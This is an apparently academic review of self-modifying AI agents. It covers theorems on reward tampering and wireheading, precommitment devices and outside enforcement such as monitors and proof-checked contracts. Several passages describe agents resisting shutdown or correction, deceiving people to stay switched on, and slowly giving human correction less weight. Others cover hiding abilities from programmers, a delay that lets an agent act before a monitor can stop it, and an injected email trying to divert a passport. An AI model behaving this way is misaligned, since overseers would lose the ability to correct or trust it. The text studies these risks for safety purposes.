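| Realistic | its present function | its actual successor | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic program counts 1 for every step, for a discounted total of 10. The ignorant program predicts that it will keep playing well, so the command seems to make no difference. The realistic program counts 0.6 for the last good move and then 0.1 for each step by a successor that no longer plays to win. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total is 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5.

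### What the three theorems prove

Theorem 14 in the 2016 paper is about hedonistic agents, which judge the future by the utility functions they will have then. Such an agent can install the constant function u′ = 1 at every step and get the highest possible total, 1/(1 − γ), whatever moves it makes, so no other policy can beat this one. This remains true even if the agent correctly predicts how its successor will play, because the successor's moves no longer affect the total.

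Such an agent might not care afterwards whether anyone switches it off. In the worst case, it cares only about surviving to enjoy its deluded rewards, and Everitt and colleagues compare such an agent to a more intelligent computer virus. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) similarly argues that if an agent tries to maximize all the reward it will ever receive, the mere possibility of tampering later would give it a strong reason to stay switched on and to deceive people in the meantime.

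Theorem 15 concerns ignorant agents, which predict the future as if their present policy will choose every later action, even if they replace it. Suppose two policies differ only in which successor they install at one step. The modification itself affects neither the world nor the utility function, so the agent predicts the same future under both policies and values them equally. It is therefore indifferent between successors and may install any of them. The danger is that it will modify itself by accident. For example, a Mars rover might drive into a rock that damages its computer because its planning ignores how a damaged rover would drive.

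Theorem 16 concerns a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy, π_1. At every later step, whatever the agent has observed, its current policy picks an action exactly as good, by the original utility function, as the one π_1 would pick.

The proof is by induction on time steps. Suppose the agent is still choosing optimally at step t, and consider a successor that would act suboptimally after one possible observation, e′. If the agent installed π_1 instead, it would earn the same from its current move, do at least as well after every other observation, and do better after e′. Because the agent assigns e′ a positive probability, installing the suboptimal successor is worth strictly less, so an optimal agent won't do it. The successor it does install is therefore optimal too, and the same argument applies at the next step.

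Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proved a weaker version earlier. His agent changes itself only for a strict improvement, and he showed that it never finds one. Everitt and colleagues point out that this shows only that one of the agent's best policies leaves it unmodified. They add that the same is true of ignorant agents, whose ties Hibbard's rule would always settle in favour of no change. Theorem 16 covers all the best policies, however the agent breaks ties. Schmidhuber's standard machine also requires a strict gain, but he described a variant that accepts any rewrite it can prove harmless. That variant would be dangerous with an ignorant agent's values, because an ignorant agent sees no harm in any successor.

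The 2016 paper concludes that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of modifying itself and judges them by its current utility function. *The Veto Variable* (2026) gives the result in the same form.

"Harmless" here means harmless by the current utility function. A realistic agent may still rewrite itself, for instance to run faster while making equally good moves. It may also remove features its designers wanted. For example, designers often make an agent occasionally try apparently inferior actions to learn about its surroundings. This exploration usually lowers expected utility, so a realistic agent may modify itself to never explore.

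### Where a realistic agent still needs a device

The values in the table imply that the hedonistic program would give up as much as 4 to have a lock on its utility function removed. The ignorant program would give up nothing to get such a lock, like the naive agent that expects to keep its plan. The realistic program would also give up nothing, but for a better reason, since it won't run the command anyway. An agent's lack of interest in binding itself is therefore poor evidence about whether it is safe.

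A precommitment device is useful to a realistic agent only when one of the theorem's assumptions fails. The first assumption, modification-independence, is that the agent's utility and its beliefs about the world don't depend on how it has modified itself. This assumption fails in Omohundro's exceptions. A utility function that rewards its own deletion depends directly on the modification, and a rival that reads the agent's code will react to what it finds there. In these cases a realistic agent may well change its objective, but it does so because the change is better by its present objective, so its earlier self has no reason to prevent it.

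A designer could deliberately break the assumption by making the utility function punish every self-modification. Everitt and colleagues consider this unnecessary, and it could also rule out useful changes such as faster code. Omohundro doubted that it would work, because a capable system built with an aversion to editing itself would look for a way around it, perhaps by building a second program to do the computations it couldn't do itself.

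The theorem also assumes that the agent knows exactly which successor each action installs, but real agents would have to learn this. If the chess program doesn't know that a certain string of text resets its utility function, it might send the string for some unrelated reason, and its realistic values would not help. An agent that suspects such gaps in its knowledge has a reason to bind itself even though it would never knowingly corrupt its objective. The Gödel machine in effect binds itself by refusing every edit it can't prove beneficial.

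The guarantee covers only histories that the agent's own choices can produce. Suppose a chess program never gives away its queen for nothing. It could install a successor that plays perfectly in every position the program expects to reach but would reset its own utility after giving away the queen. This doesn't lower the program's expected utility, because the program doesn't expect to make that mistake. If a hardware error then makes the move, the successor resets its utility. A backup restraint would be valuable here, but an agent certain of its own future moves would assign it no value.

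The model includes only changes that the agent makes to itself. Hibbard's proof similarly assumes that the environment can't read or write the agent's program. If the realistic chess program thinks there is a 2% chance that an intruder will send the command at the next step, it should give up as much as 2% of 4.5, or 0.09, for a lock that would prevent this. The same reasoning applies to changes by a legitimate overseer, so a realistic agent also has a reason to resist correction. However, *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a way to construct goals that accept updates.

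All three value functions also discount by a constant factor γ. If the agent instead has a present bias, its successor may disagree with it even though u never changes, and the step-by-step proof no longer holds. The agent might then be able to use rewriting its own discounting as a precommitment device.

### An honest objective with a false input

A realistic agent refrains from changing its utility function, but the theorem doesn't rule out changing what the function measures. Everitt and colleagues' chess program gets its utility from a reward number it receives. It won't rewrite the function to return 1, but it may reprogram the chessboard to report wins that never happened. Omohundro gave a similar warning about a robot that tries to maximize a register counting the games it has won. It could increase the count without playing.

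Ring and Orseau formalized this problem in 2011 with a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent alter its own observations. As Hibbard recounts their argument, an agent that values reward will use the box once its confidence P that the box exists is high enough. Using the box is worth at least P per step, since the box gives the maximum reward of 1. If the agent would earn an average of r without using the box in a world where it exists, not using it is worth at most rP + (1 − P). For r = 0.6, the agent will certainly prefer the box once P is above about 0.71.

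Hibbard's solution is a model-based utility function. The agent first learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then calculates its utility from the state of the world in that model. He noticed that when his dogs are out of sight, he judges their happiness in a similar way, from what he believes about them.

In one example, a variable that the agent can observe directly is set randomly to true or false every four steps. The agent earns a utility of 1 whenever its action matches the variable. By watching, it can predict the variable correctly on three steps out of four and has to guess on the fourth, so it averages 0.875. If it fed itself false observations, it would lose track of the variable and average 0.5, so it keeps watching. If its utility depended on matching its observations instead, it could fix them at one value and score 1 every time.

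Hibbard demonstrated this with two examples but did not prove it for a broad class of agents. The designers have to describe what they care about well enough for the agent to find it in a model that it hasn't learned yet. An agent in a perfectly predictable world would also have no reason to keep watching once it had learned the rules. Everitt and Hutter's companion paper, *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), shows that calculating utility from the state of the world doesn't by itself prevent self-delusion. If the state includes the device that fakes the reward, and the utility function counts the faked reward, the agent can still maximize its utility by deluding itself.

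*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) compares its solution with refusing an addictive drug. Hibbard wrote that he does not become a methamphetamine addict because he can foresee that addiction would change his motives, so that he would stop valuing his health and his relations with his wife, which he values now. A realistic agent reasons the same way about changing its objective. This reasoning explains why many people refuse the drug without needing anyone to lock it away.

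The comparison does not explain why people who care about their health sometimes take the drug anyway. They may have a present bias or mistakenly believe that one dose won't change them, and the theorem excludes both possibilities. Hibbard accepts that his agent needs an accurate model of the world, but argues that an agent without one would have simpler and more serious problems, just as he might shoot himself while drying his hair if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer.

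### How small errors can grow

Theorem 16 also requires the agent to choose the best action every time. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) studies agents with four kinds of imperfection, each limited in size. An agent might choose slightly inferior actions, have a slightly incorrect utility function, hold slightly wrong beliefs about its environment, or discount the future too steeply. Only choosing inferior actions lets misalignment grow over time, and the growth can be exponential.

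They call an agent an ε-optimizer if its choice is worth at most ε less than the best choice available. Suppose an agent meets this standard at the start and can then modify itself. Its expected loss from step t onwards, measured from step t, can be as large as about

min(ε/γ^{t−1}, 1/(1 − γ))

Because the agent discounts future utility, a loss of δ at step t counts for only γ^{t−1}δ when it chooses its first successor. The agent tolerates this loss as long as γ^{t−1}δ is at most ε, so δ can be as large as ε/γ^{t−1}. The second term caps the loss, because the agent can't lose more than all the utility there is.

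With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the agent can lose at most 10. The limit on its loss is 0.1 at step 1, about 1 at step 23 and 10 by step 45. Tětek and colleagues construct a series of policies, each of which installs the next, to show that such losses can happen. With these numbers, the agent could choose the right action for 44 steps and the wrong one forever after. Its loss measured from step 1 would be less than 0.1 out of 10, so it would still be an ε-optimizer. With γ = 0.99, the limit takes about 229 steps to grow tenfold instead of 22.

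An ε-optimizer that can't modify itself must choose within ε of the optimum in every situation, so its loss never exceeds ε. A self-modifying agent only has to do this at the start, after which a worse successor makes the choices. The formula's limit on the agent's loss holds only on average. It may install a successor that fails completely after some rare observation, because this adds very little to the agent's expected loss.

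The other three imperfections can reduce the utility an agent achieves, but the loss doesn't grow. If γ = 0.9 and the agent's utility function is off by up to 0.01 at each step, it can lose at most 0.2 out of 10. With a 1% error in its beliefs about the environment, it can lose up to about 1.65. In both cases the agent optimizes perfectly for a slightly wrong utility function or slightly wrong beliefs, and by Theorem 16 it never installs a successor that does worse according to them. These agents therefore lose no more than similar ones that can't modify themselves.

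This is less reassuring than it sounds, because those beliefs are only about the environment. The agent is still assumed to know what each successor would do. If it installs a successor it has misjudged, it has chosen an inferior action by the model's standards, which is the imperfection whose effects can grow.

Discounting also affects how much the agent would give up for a device. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, a device that prevented the whole decline would be worth at most 0.1 to the agent at step 1, even if its successors would otherwise lose everything from step 45 on. As Tětek and colleagues say, this doesn't matter if discounted utility is all anyone cares about. But designers may use a discount factor only because the distant future is too hard to compute. The agent would then have almost no reason to adopt a restraint that its designers have a strong reason to want.

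All of this describes the worst case, and the model includes no overseers who could correct the agent. The model also doesn't show what an agent would do if it knew how large its errors were. Tětek and colleagues wonder whether such an agent would be more reluctant to modify itself, but note that its reasoning about its errors would be subject to the same errors.

### Newer results and objections

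*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) studies an agent that, like the Gödel machine, edits itself only after proving that the edit raises its utility, but here the proof concerns only an immediate increase. Such an agent might make its internal models more flexible because they would then fit its existing data better. But a learner can generalize reliably from limited data only if the flexibility of its models is bounded. A series of edits, each a proven improvement, could remove that bound and destroy the agent's ability to learn. This doesn't contradict Theorem 16, since a realistic agent would count the later losses, but it does show that requiring a proof gives little protection if the proof covers only an edit's immediate effect.

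Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) build on this result in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*. They describe a learner that receives both task reward and human correction, and gradually edits its learning rule to give correction less weight. Corrections change it less and less, though it stays competent and may still pass familiar tests. Its objective could remain the same throughout, so locking the utility function would not prevent this. A device meant to keep an agent correctable would also have to protect the way it learns.

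Philosophers have questioned the more general claim that intelligent agents will protect their goals. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) that being rational about means does not require an agent to keep its goals. An agent is irrational about means if it has a goal and fails to take the necessary means to it. But an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so there is no moment when it has the goal and fails to take those means.

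The realistic agent seems to escape this argument because it chooses u_{t+1} at step t, while it still has u_t, and u_t also assigns values to later outcomes. A chess program whose objective includes winning tomorrow's games makes a mistake today if it changes itself into one that will lose them. In a LessWrong discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a critic suggests that AI systems may well value all future states by their current standards.

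*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) finds a different gap in the related argument that agents will try to preserve themselves. Self-preservation may help an agent achieve one of its goals without helping it achieve its goals as a whole, so the argument needs assumptions about what the goals are and how much each one matters. The same objection would apply to an argument that an agent will protect each of its goals separately. It is weaker against Theorem 16, where a single utility function combines everything the agent wants.

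These objections weaken Omohundro's claim that almost all advanced systems would protect their goals, though the theorems still hold. Theorem 16 assumes that the agent judges the future by its present objective, and intelligence alone doesn't guarantee that it will. The hedonistic chess program will replace its objective as soon as it finds the bug, however intelligent it is and even if it makes no mistakes by its own standards.

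## The devices an agent can use on itself

An agent that expects its later self to choose badly has to change something about that choice beforehand: which options will be available, what penalties they will carry, who will decide, what the later self will know, or what it will want. *Rules Within or Without*, an article on Adam Smith's ideas about self-control, explains that since the 1980s researchers have distinguished external devices, which people use to change their surroundings in advance, from internal tactics such as resolutions. The distinction is less clear for a program that can edit itself, because its own code is one of the things it can change in advance.

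### Removing an option

The simplest device removes the tempting option, as the ropes did for Ulysses. A program could delete the interface that accepts a tampering command, or destroy its only copy of the password for editing its reward function. The later self may still want the option but can no longer take it. Removal works whether the later self has shifted weights or a new objective, though a self with a new objective may look for another way to pursue it.

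Blocking one well-chosen option can be enough to prevent all tampering. In an earlier example with β = 1/2, an agent could tamper in period 1, 2 or 3 for an immediate 3, 5 or 8, or work honestly until period 4 for 13. It tampered in period 1 because it foresaw that it would tamper later anyway. If it blocks only the period-3 option, it keeps working in periods 1 and 2, because it values the future 13 at half, or 6.5, which is more than the 3 or 5 it would get by tampering.

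Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016), in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, studied how much such removals can achieve in general. They represent a task as a network of points joined by one-way links. The agent travels from a start to a finish and collects a reward on each link, but it overweights the next link's reward by a bias factor b (1/β in the earlier notation). In some networks, the share of the best possible total that a sophisticated agent collects shrinks exponentially as the network grows, while a naive agent always collects at least 1/b of that total. Sophistication is safer when the links carry costs instead of rewards, since a sophisticated agent's total cost is never more than b times the minimum.

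Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, for any k above 2, the agent can guarantee itself at least 1/nᵏ of the best total by removing at most 2/k of the links, where n is the number of points and is larger than b. Because the bias can exaggerate a reward by at most a factor of b, the agent can't fall from a very large total to a very small one without passing through rewards of intermediate size. It can prevent the drop by removing all the links in one band of sizes, except those on the best path. The proof divides the range of sizes into k overlapping bands, with no link in more than two of them, so at least one band contains no more than 2/k of the links.

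This result is about how fast losses grow, and the guarantee is weak. Removing a tenth of the links means k = 20. In a network of 100 points, the agent can then be sure of only 1/10⁴⁰ of the best total.

The agent gets a much stronger guarantee if it can add a link that has no reward but leads past the temptations to a later point. The best path has at most n links, so at least one of them has at least 1/n of the path's total reward, and the agent can send itself straight to that link. This guarantees at least 1/(bn) of the best total, or 1/200 when b = 2 and n = 100. In some networks, however, no such shortcut improves on what the agent would have collected without it.

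Removing an option makes the agent less flexible, since the deleted interface may also have had good uses. The later self can get around the removal by restoring the option, for instance by resetting a password, or by finding another route to the same result.

### Attaching a penalty or a reward

A penalty leaves the agent able to tamper but makes tampering worth less, and if the penalty works, the agent never incurs it. When tampering was worth 8 to the period-2 self and finishing the task was worth 5, a penalty just above 3 at the moment of tampering was enough to make finishing the better choice.

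A penalty too small to prevent tampering leaves the agent worse off than no penalty. Suppose the agent's β is 0.5 but it expects 0.6. It predicts that finishing will be worth 6 in period 2, so to be safe it sets a penalty of 2.5, which lowers the value of tampering to 5.5. In period 2, finishing is worth only 5, so the agent tampers and incurs the penalty. Seen from period 1, this outcome is worth 2.75, compared with 4 if the agent had tampered without a penalty.

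A penalty also works only if the later self cares about what it would lose, so penalties work better when the weights on an agent's goals shift than when the goals are replaced. If a fault has already set a chess program's utility to 1 in every situation, no fine can lower it. A later self that does care may still avoid the penalty by hiding what it did or recovering its deposit first.

An agent can also reward itself for sticking to its plan. Kleinberg and colleagues let their planner pay any amount B before it starts and place rewards totaling B along its path. In the example with payoffs of 3, 5, 8 and 13, the agent doubles immediate payoffs (b = 2), so in period 3 it counts the 8 as 16 and prefers it to the 13. A bonus of slightly over 1.5 for resisting in period 3 also counts double, which is enough to make the agent wait for the 13. The agent then resists in periods 1 and 2 as well.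 It pays about 1.5, which feels like 3, and its total, including the bonus, rises from 3 to about 14.5.

There is a limit to what the agent will add:

B ≤ (R_best − R_now)/(b − 1)

Here R_best is the total on the best path and R_now is what the agent would collect without the device. Paying B in advance feels like losing bB, so the agent must expect to collect at least R_now + bB. It can collect at most R_best + B, if it follows the best path and gets its own money back. Setting the first amount no higher than the second and rearranging gives the limit, which is 10 in the example.

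On some networks the agent won't add a large enough bonus to keep itself going. Suppose b = 4 and the agent passes a series of exits. The first is worth 1, and each later one is worth 12/7, or about 1.71, times as much as the one before. At the first exit, the agent counts the 1 as 4 and the next exit as 1.71. To continue, it would need a bonus of about 0.57, which it would count as 2.29, enough to make up the difference. But reaching the second exit gains it only 0.71, so by the formula it will add at most 0.24. The bonus it needs at every later exit is also more than it will add, so it leaves at the first exit with 1, although the exit ten further on is worth 219.

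Kleinberg and colleagues prove this for exits that grow by a factor of b(b − 1)/(2b − 1). That factor is above 1 only when b is more than about 2.62, so the construction requires a strong bias. Removing exits works far better on the same network. If the agent with b = 4 blocks just the two exits before the last, the final reward is about five times the largest reward it could still take earlier, so it continues to the end and collects the full 219.

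Larger rewards can even backfire. In another of their examples, b is 2 and a job's first step costs 3. The agent can then finish at a cost of 3, or put the work off and finish at a cost of 5.

- For a prize of 9, the agent does the job. It knows that if it delayed, the 5 would eventually feel like 10 and it would give up, so it would have to finish promptly. From the start, the job looks like 2 × 3 + 3 = 9.
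- For a prize of 10, the last step is worth taking even after a delay, so the agent knows it would delay. The job now looks like 2 × 3 + 5 = 11, and the agent never starts.
- For a prize of 11, the agent starts again but takes the more expensive route.

### Handing control to someone else

An agent can give someone else the power to make or block a later choice, instead of fixing that choice itself. The agent that handed its task to a more reliable worker for a payoff of 9 did this, and so did Ulysses when he gave orders to his crew. In *Picoeconomics*, the psychiatrist Ainslie (1992) calls a device "extrapsychic" if it arranges for physical or social influences to act on a person's later motivation. He cites the ancient physician Galen, who advised anyone trying to control his passions to find someone to point out his every error.

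Unlike a fixed rule, a guardian can respond to events the agent didn't foresee, but the agent has to accept the guardian's mistakes and trust its motives. The agent could appoint a copy of itself, which would share its objective but might also share the flaw that is about to corrupt the original.

The later self can get around a guardian by persuading, deceiving or bribing it. Ulysses's order to tighten the ropes worked because the crew knew which of his commands to ignore. A guardian that receives messages from a program needs a similar way to distinguish instructions sent before the corruption from those sent after it.

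### Limiting later information or ability

An agent can also keep its later self from learning about an option or from being able to use it. According to Seneca, Julius Caesar burned letters that other men had written to his rival Pompey, because he preferred not to learn anything that might make him angry.

Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that a machine might reduce its later self's intelligence and resources, or withhold and corrupt the information its later self receives. The later self would mostly share its past self's preferences, and would know both what those preferences were and that its past self had been better at making decisions. It might then follow the old plan, because trying to improve on the plan would risk a bad mistake.

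In the tampering example, suppose the period-2 self would succeed in tampering with probability p and would get nothing if it failed. Tampering is then worth 8p and finishing the task is worth 5, so the later self finishes the task if p is below 5/8. The earlier self could lower p by erasing what it knows about the reward program, but it might need that knowledge for its work. If erasing it cut the chance of finishing the task to 60%, trying to finish would be worth only 3, and the earlier self would have to push p below 3/8.

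Miller and Yampolskiy point out that the method fails if the later self could face too many different situations for its past self to specify what to do in each. It also requires the two selves to want mostly the same things, because a self with a completely new objective would have little reason to defer. If the later self can still learn, it can undo the device by rediscovering what its past self erased.

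### Rewriting later preferences

A program may have a remedy that people mostly lack, which is to change what its later self will want. Miller and Yampolskiy's agent, which gives a payment t days away a weight of 1/(1 + t), plans on Monday to wait for the 30 but takes the 16 on Tuesday. Their proposal is to replace the weight with

1/(1 + t + m)

where m is the time since the agent made the change. If it makes the change on Monday, m is 1 on Tuesday, and each payment keeps the weight it had on Monday.

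| When the agent compares them | Value of 16 on Tuesday | Value of 30 on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 16/2 = 8 | 30/3 = 10 |
| Tuesday, without the change | 16/1 = 16 | 30/2 = 15 |
| Tuesday, after a change on Monday | 16/2 = 8 | 30/3 = 10 |

The new formula ties weights to calendar dates, which is Tyson's condition for an agent never to change its mind. The agent's preferences at the time it makes the change therefore govern its later choices. If it waited until Tuesday to make the change, m would be 0 that day and it would still take the 16. After the change, the agent becomes steadily more patient. On the first day it gives tomorrow half the weight of today, and nine days later it gives tomorrow 10/11 of that day's weight.

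If an agent changes its own preferences in advance, its later self agrees with the plan and has no reason to change them back, even if it can. With the other devices, the later self still wants to escape. Changing preferences is a remedy for shifting weights, but it offers little protection against a fault that would overwrite the objective, because the fault could overwrite the new preferences too.

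Miller and Yampolskiy give six reasons why an agent might not change its utility function, at least at first. One is that its creators may have prevented it from doing so, perhaps to protect a function they believed was safe. A restriction meant to prevent corruption would then also prevent the agent from repairing the function.

The agent may also not want to make the change. Its utility function might penalize any modification, or its goals might conflict in a way it doesn't want to resolve. Miller and Yampolskiy compare this to a man who most wants to marry a very charitable person, but dislikes how such people put strangers ahead of their families. He could be better off without the dislike, yet might feel that losing it would change him too much.

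An agent that can easily bind its later self in some other way doesn't need to rewrite its preferences. An agent planning to turn against its programmers might also postpone the rewrite to avoid revealing that it can alter its preferences. An agent racing to claim the resources of an expanding universe might be too busy, because it would permanently lose some of them with every nanosecond it spent on the rewrite.

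The last reason is that the formula depends on elapsed time, which can differ between clocks. Under relativity, less time passes for an agent that travels near the speed of light or stays close to a black hole. An agent that expected to do either would have to decide whose time m should measure. If it sent a copy of itself to another solar system, the copy could return with a smaller m and different preferences. Miller and Yampolskiy advise programmers who can choose a machine's utility function to choose one with consistent preferences from the start.

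### What makes a device hold

For a device to hold, the agent has to set it up before the corruption, it has to cover the route the later self will take, and the later self must be unable to alter whatever keeps it in place. (A rewrite of preferences can do without the last condition, as long as the later self really does agree with the plan.)

Deciding when to use a device is simple if the agent knows when the temptation will come, as the agent choosing between Tuesday and Wednesday does. It is harder when corruption is gradual. The learner that slowly gives human correction less weight, for example, has no obvious last day on which it would still want to protect itself. An agent that isn't sure when its objective will start to change has to act early, while the danger still looks remote and the device's drawbacks are immediate.

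To cover the right route, the agent has to predict how its later self will act as well as what it will want. For example, locking the reward function doesn't help if a fault in the GPS receiver can make a car appear to have arrived. The later self may also be more capable than the self that built the device, and may find routes that the earlier self never considered. The device only has to block or spoil the routes that the later self would find and prefer to the plan.

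Ulysses's ropes met the last condition because the men who could untie him had wax in their ears and couldn't hear the Sirens. His crew's oath not to eat the Sun god's cattle didn't meet it, because keeping the oath depended on the same men who would later be hungry.

### When the agent's own code holds the device

Suppose a program adds a check to its own code that blocks any edit to its reward function. If its later self can edit the code, it can delete the check and then edit the function. Adding more checks to protect the first wouldn't prevent this, because the later self could delete them too.

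Penalties have the same weakness, because the later self can delete them. Suppose tampering is worth 8, finishing the task is worth 5, and deleting a penalty takes effort worth 1. A penalty of 1,000 then deters no more than a penalty of 1, since the later self can delete either one and tamper for a net gain of 7. Four locks that each took one unit of effort to remove would be enough to deter tampering, since it would then be worth only 4. But if the later self can replace the program that runs all four locks in a single edit, they deter tampering no more than one lock would.

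This regress stops if the later self doesn't want to remove the check. The realistic agent leaves its objective alone because it doesn't want to change it, and so does Miller and Yampolskiy's agent after its rewrite. A check in such an agent's code can still prevent accidents, such as the agent sending a harmful command without knowing what it does. But the agent would refrain from deliberate tampering even without the check.

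A lock in the agent's own code can also be enough if the corruption is temporary. A lock that takes an hour to remove will outlast a temptation that lasts ten minutes. It will only delay an agent whose objective has changed permanently.

Otherwise the chain of checks has to end in something the later self can't change, such as hardware it can't write to or another party it can't control. Even then, someone else may also have a reason to break the commitment. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) considers a device that modifies an agent's weights (the numbers that determine a trained model's behaviour) so that it will take a certain action. The agent's user could escape the commitment by shutting the agent down.

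### Enforcement from outside

Recent work on contracts between software agents shows what outside enforcement can add. Most of this work concerns promises between different parties, but an agent that doesn't trust its later self has a similar problem.

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), Wyse, Bustos and colleagues had pairs of language-model agents play a board game in which they paid coloured chips to move. Each player lacked one colour, and the two could promise to pay for each other's later moves. Without enforcement, players failed to make 32% of the promised payments on average, either by choice or because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1% to 94% across the six models, which included older ones such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. When a program made the agreed payments automatically, the players' joint score rose from 77% to 89% of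 the maximum.

Enforcement didn't always help. In another version, the contract was conversational: a separate language model read the players' negotiation and decided which moves the contract covered. On boards where each player needed the other's help, both players finished in 46% of games with this contract, compared with 61% without a contract and 79% with the automatic one. The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, usually too few to reach the goal. But players with the conversational contract made fewer additional deals, often saying that the contract made them unnecessary. A device that covers only part of the route can therefore do harm if the agent relies on it too much.

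*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) found that language-model agents broke contracts when it was convenient, and concluded that reliable compliance will probably require real institutional incentives.

A simple form of outside enforcement is a monitor that can stop the agent. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, distinguish soft enforcement, which relies on the agent to keep to the limits it is given, from hard enforcement, in which an external monitor checks each action afterwards and halts the agent if it has broken a limit. In one trial, a runaway agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, had used 56,000 by the time the monitor halted it. The monitor can count the tokens used in a call to the model only when the call is over, so it can prevent the next call but not stop the current one.

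A delay like this matters little for overspending, which builds up over many steps, but much more for tampering. If a single action can replace the agent's reward function, a monitor that checks afterwards can't prevent the replacement, though it could still limit what the changed agent does next.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system that checks each of an agent's actions before it happens. The agent runs inside a sealed environment called the Airlock and can affect the outside world only through the Airlock's tools. A contract states in a formal language what must remain true. Before each use of a tool, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action will keep the contract in every case that a model of the tool allows. The Airlock works out what needs proving, checks the proof, and blocks the action if the proof fails.

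Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a travel agency's agent that arranges a trip for a family. Its contract lets it commit at most 2,000 euros, book only hotels with a recorded rating of 7 or more, and send the family's passport only to the consulate. When the agent receives an email with instructions to send the passport to another address, it tries to comply. It can't prove that the address is on the approved list, so the Airlock blocks the request. This works without detecting that the email was a trick or identifying the agent's goals. They prove that, if their assumptions about the system hold, even a malicious agent can't break the contract.

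The Airlock is designed for people who want to bind an assistant and for clients who hire someone else's agent. But an agent could bind its own later actions with a similar contract, including a clause that its reward function must not change. The contract would stay in force even if the agent's objective changed, because the guarantee doesn't depend on what the agent wants.

The design addresses all three conditions for a device to hold. The Airlock starts a contract only from a state that satisfies it and does not take over one already running, so the agent has to sign before it tampers. The Airlock also keeps the passwords and other credentials, and the agent can't reach the Airlock's memory or files. The guarantee would still hold if the agent had some other way to act on the world, as long as the models covered everything it could do that way and none of it could break the contract.

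It is still hard to write a contract that covers the right route to corruption, because the contract can leave out something its writers cared about. Ciliberto and colleagues describe a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't say that their dates must match. In the same way, a clause that protects the reward function would still let an agent feed that function false sensor readings. The agent could add a clause about the sensors, but a proof about recorded readings protects the objective only if the records match the world. Some contracts also rely on a judge, such as a language model with fixed instructions, to decide questions that no formula can settle. Ciliberto and colleagues warn that someone could write a hotel description just to win a good rating, and a later self could try to mislead a judge in the same way.

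## Keeping to a plan without a device

Devices use resources, and a later self may find a way around them. An agent that could carry out its plan when the time came would not need one. In *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, Andreou calls this resoluteness, a willingness to stick to a plan even when it conflicts with what one now prefers. If rational agents can be resolute, she suggests, they might need devices only to make up for lapses in their rationality.

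In the earlier tampering example, the sophisticated agent handed its task over for a later payoff of 9 because it foresaw that in period 2 it would tamper for 8 instead of finishing for 10. A resolute agent would keep the task and finish it without needing a lock. Viewed from period 1, finishing is worth 5 and handing the task over is worth 4.5. But in period 2 tampering will be worth 8 and finishing 5, and it is not obvious that a rational agent could then choose to finish.

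### Resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen argued in a 1990 book that an agent can keep to a plan without a device. As Lotito explains in *Resolute Choice in interaction*, a sophisticated agent adopts only plans that fit the preferences it will have later. McClennen's resolute agent adopts the plan that looks best now and lets it constrain later choices. Both agents do what they planned, but the resolute agent has more plans to choose from.

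McClennen addressed a narrower problem than tampering. In *Connections*, a later chapter of the book, he describes it as that of an agent whose way of evaluating prospects doesn't fit standard expected utility theory. Such an agent can fail to follow its plans even if its tastes never change.

McClennen argues that resolute choice, in which the later self keeps to the earlier self's plan, is feasible when both selves do better by it than they would if the earlier self couldn't rely on the later one. Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, illustrates this with Irene, who wants to diet, expects to give up, and could have her dentist wire her jaw shut. The earlier Irene values sticking to the diet at 5, the wired jaw at 4 and giving up at 1. The later Irene values them at 3, 1 and 5. If the earlier Irene expects to give up, she will choose the wire, though both selves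 would rather she stuck to the diet without it. Piper suggests that the later Irene, knowing she was spared the wire, may be grateful and relieved enough to stick to the diet.

The tampering example has the same structure. For both the period-1 self and the period-2 self, handing the task over is worth 4.5 and finishing it is worth 5. McClennen's condition holds, so the agent should be able to resolve to finish.

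The standard objection is that by period 2 nobody can hand the task over any more, just as the later Irene is already at dinner with her jaw free. On this view, the agent is choosing between 8 and 5, and it no longer matters that it would have liked the 4.5 even less. The objection relies on a principle called separability, which requires an agent to treat each choice as if the decision problem began there. McClennen rejects the principle because agents who follow it do worse by their own standards than agents who don't. Hinchman (2017) states the objectors' worry as a question: shouldn't the perspective of the self who acts determine what is rational for it? An agent in period 2 could agree with McClennen about which kind of agent does better overall and still ask why it should take the 5 instead of the 8.

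### Gauthier's argument

David Gauthier tried to supply the missing reason in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), which adapts Hume's story of two farmers. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and the other's a week later, and each would do better if they harvested together. But the first farmer is about to retire to Florida, doesn't care about his neighbour, and is a poor liar. Once his neighbour has helped him, he would only lose by returning the help. The neighbour sees this and doesn't help, so they both harvest alone.

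Gauthier concludes that the first farmer is deliberating in the wrong way. He thinks we should judge a way of deliberating by all the effects of using it, including the options it opens up. A farmer who keeps his word can give a sincere assurance and so gets the help. Because this way of deliberating serves the farmer's aims better, Gauthier thinks it is rational to adopt it and to do what it recommends, even when the farmer has nothing further to gain.

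An objector can agree that it may be rational for the farmer to turn himself into someone who keeps his word, but still hold that the help he then gives is irrational, a consequence of having made himself irrational in a useful way. Gauthier replies that reason would then be self-defeating, and that we should prefer an account on which it isn't. He admits that the objector's position is not formally inconsistent. His reply therefore gives a ground for preferring one theory of rationality to another, but someone who accepts that reason is sometimes self-defeating need not be persuaded by it.

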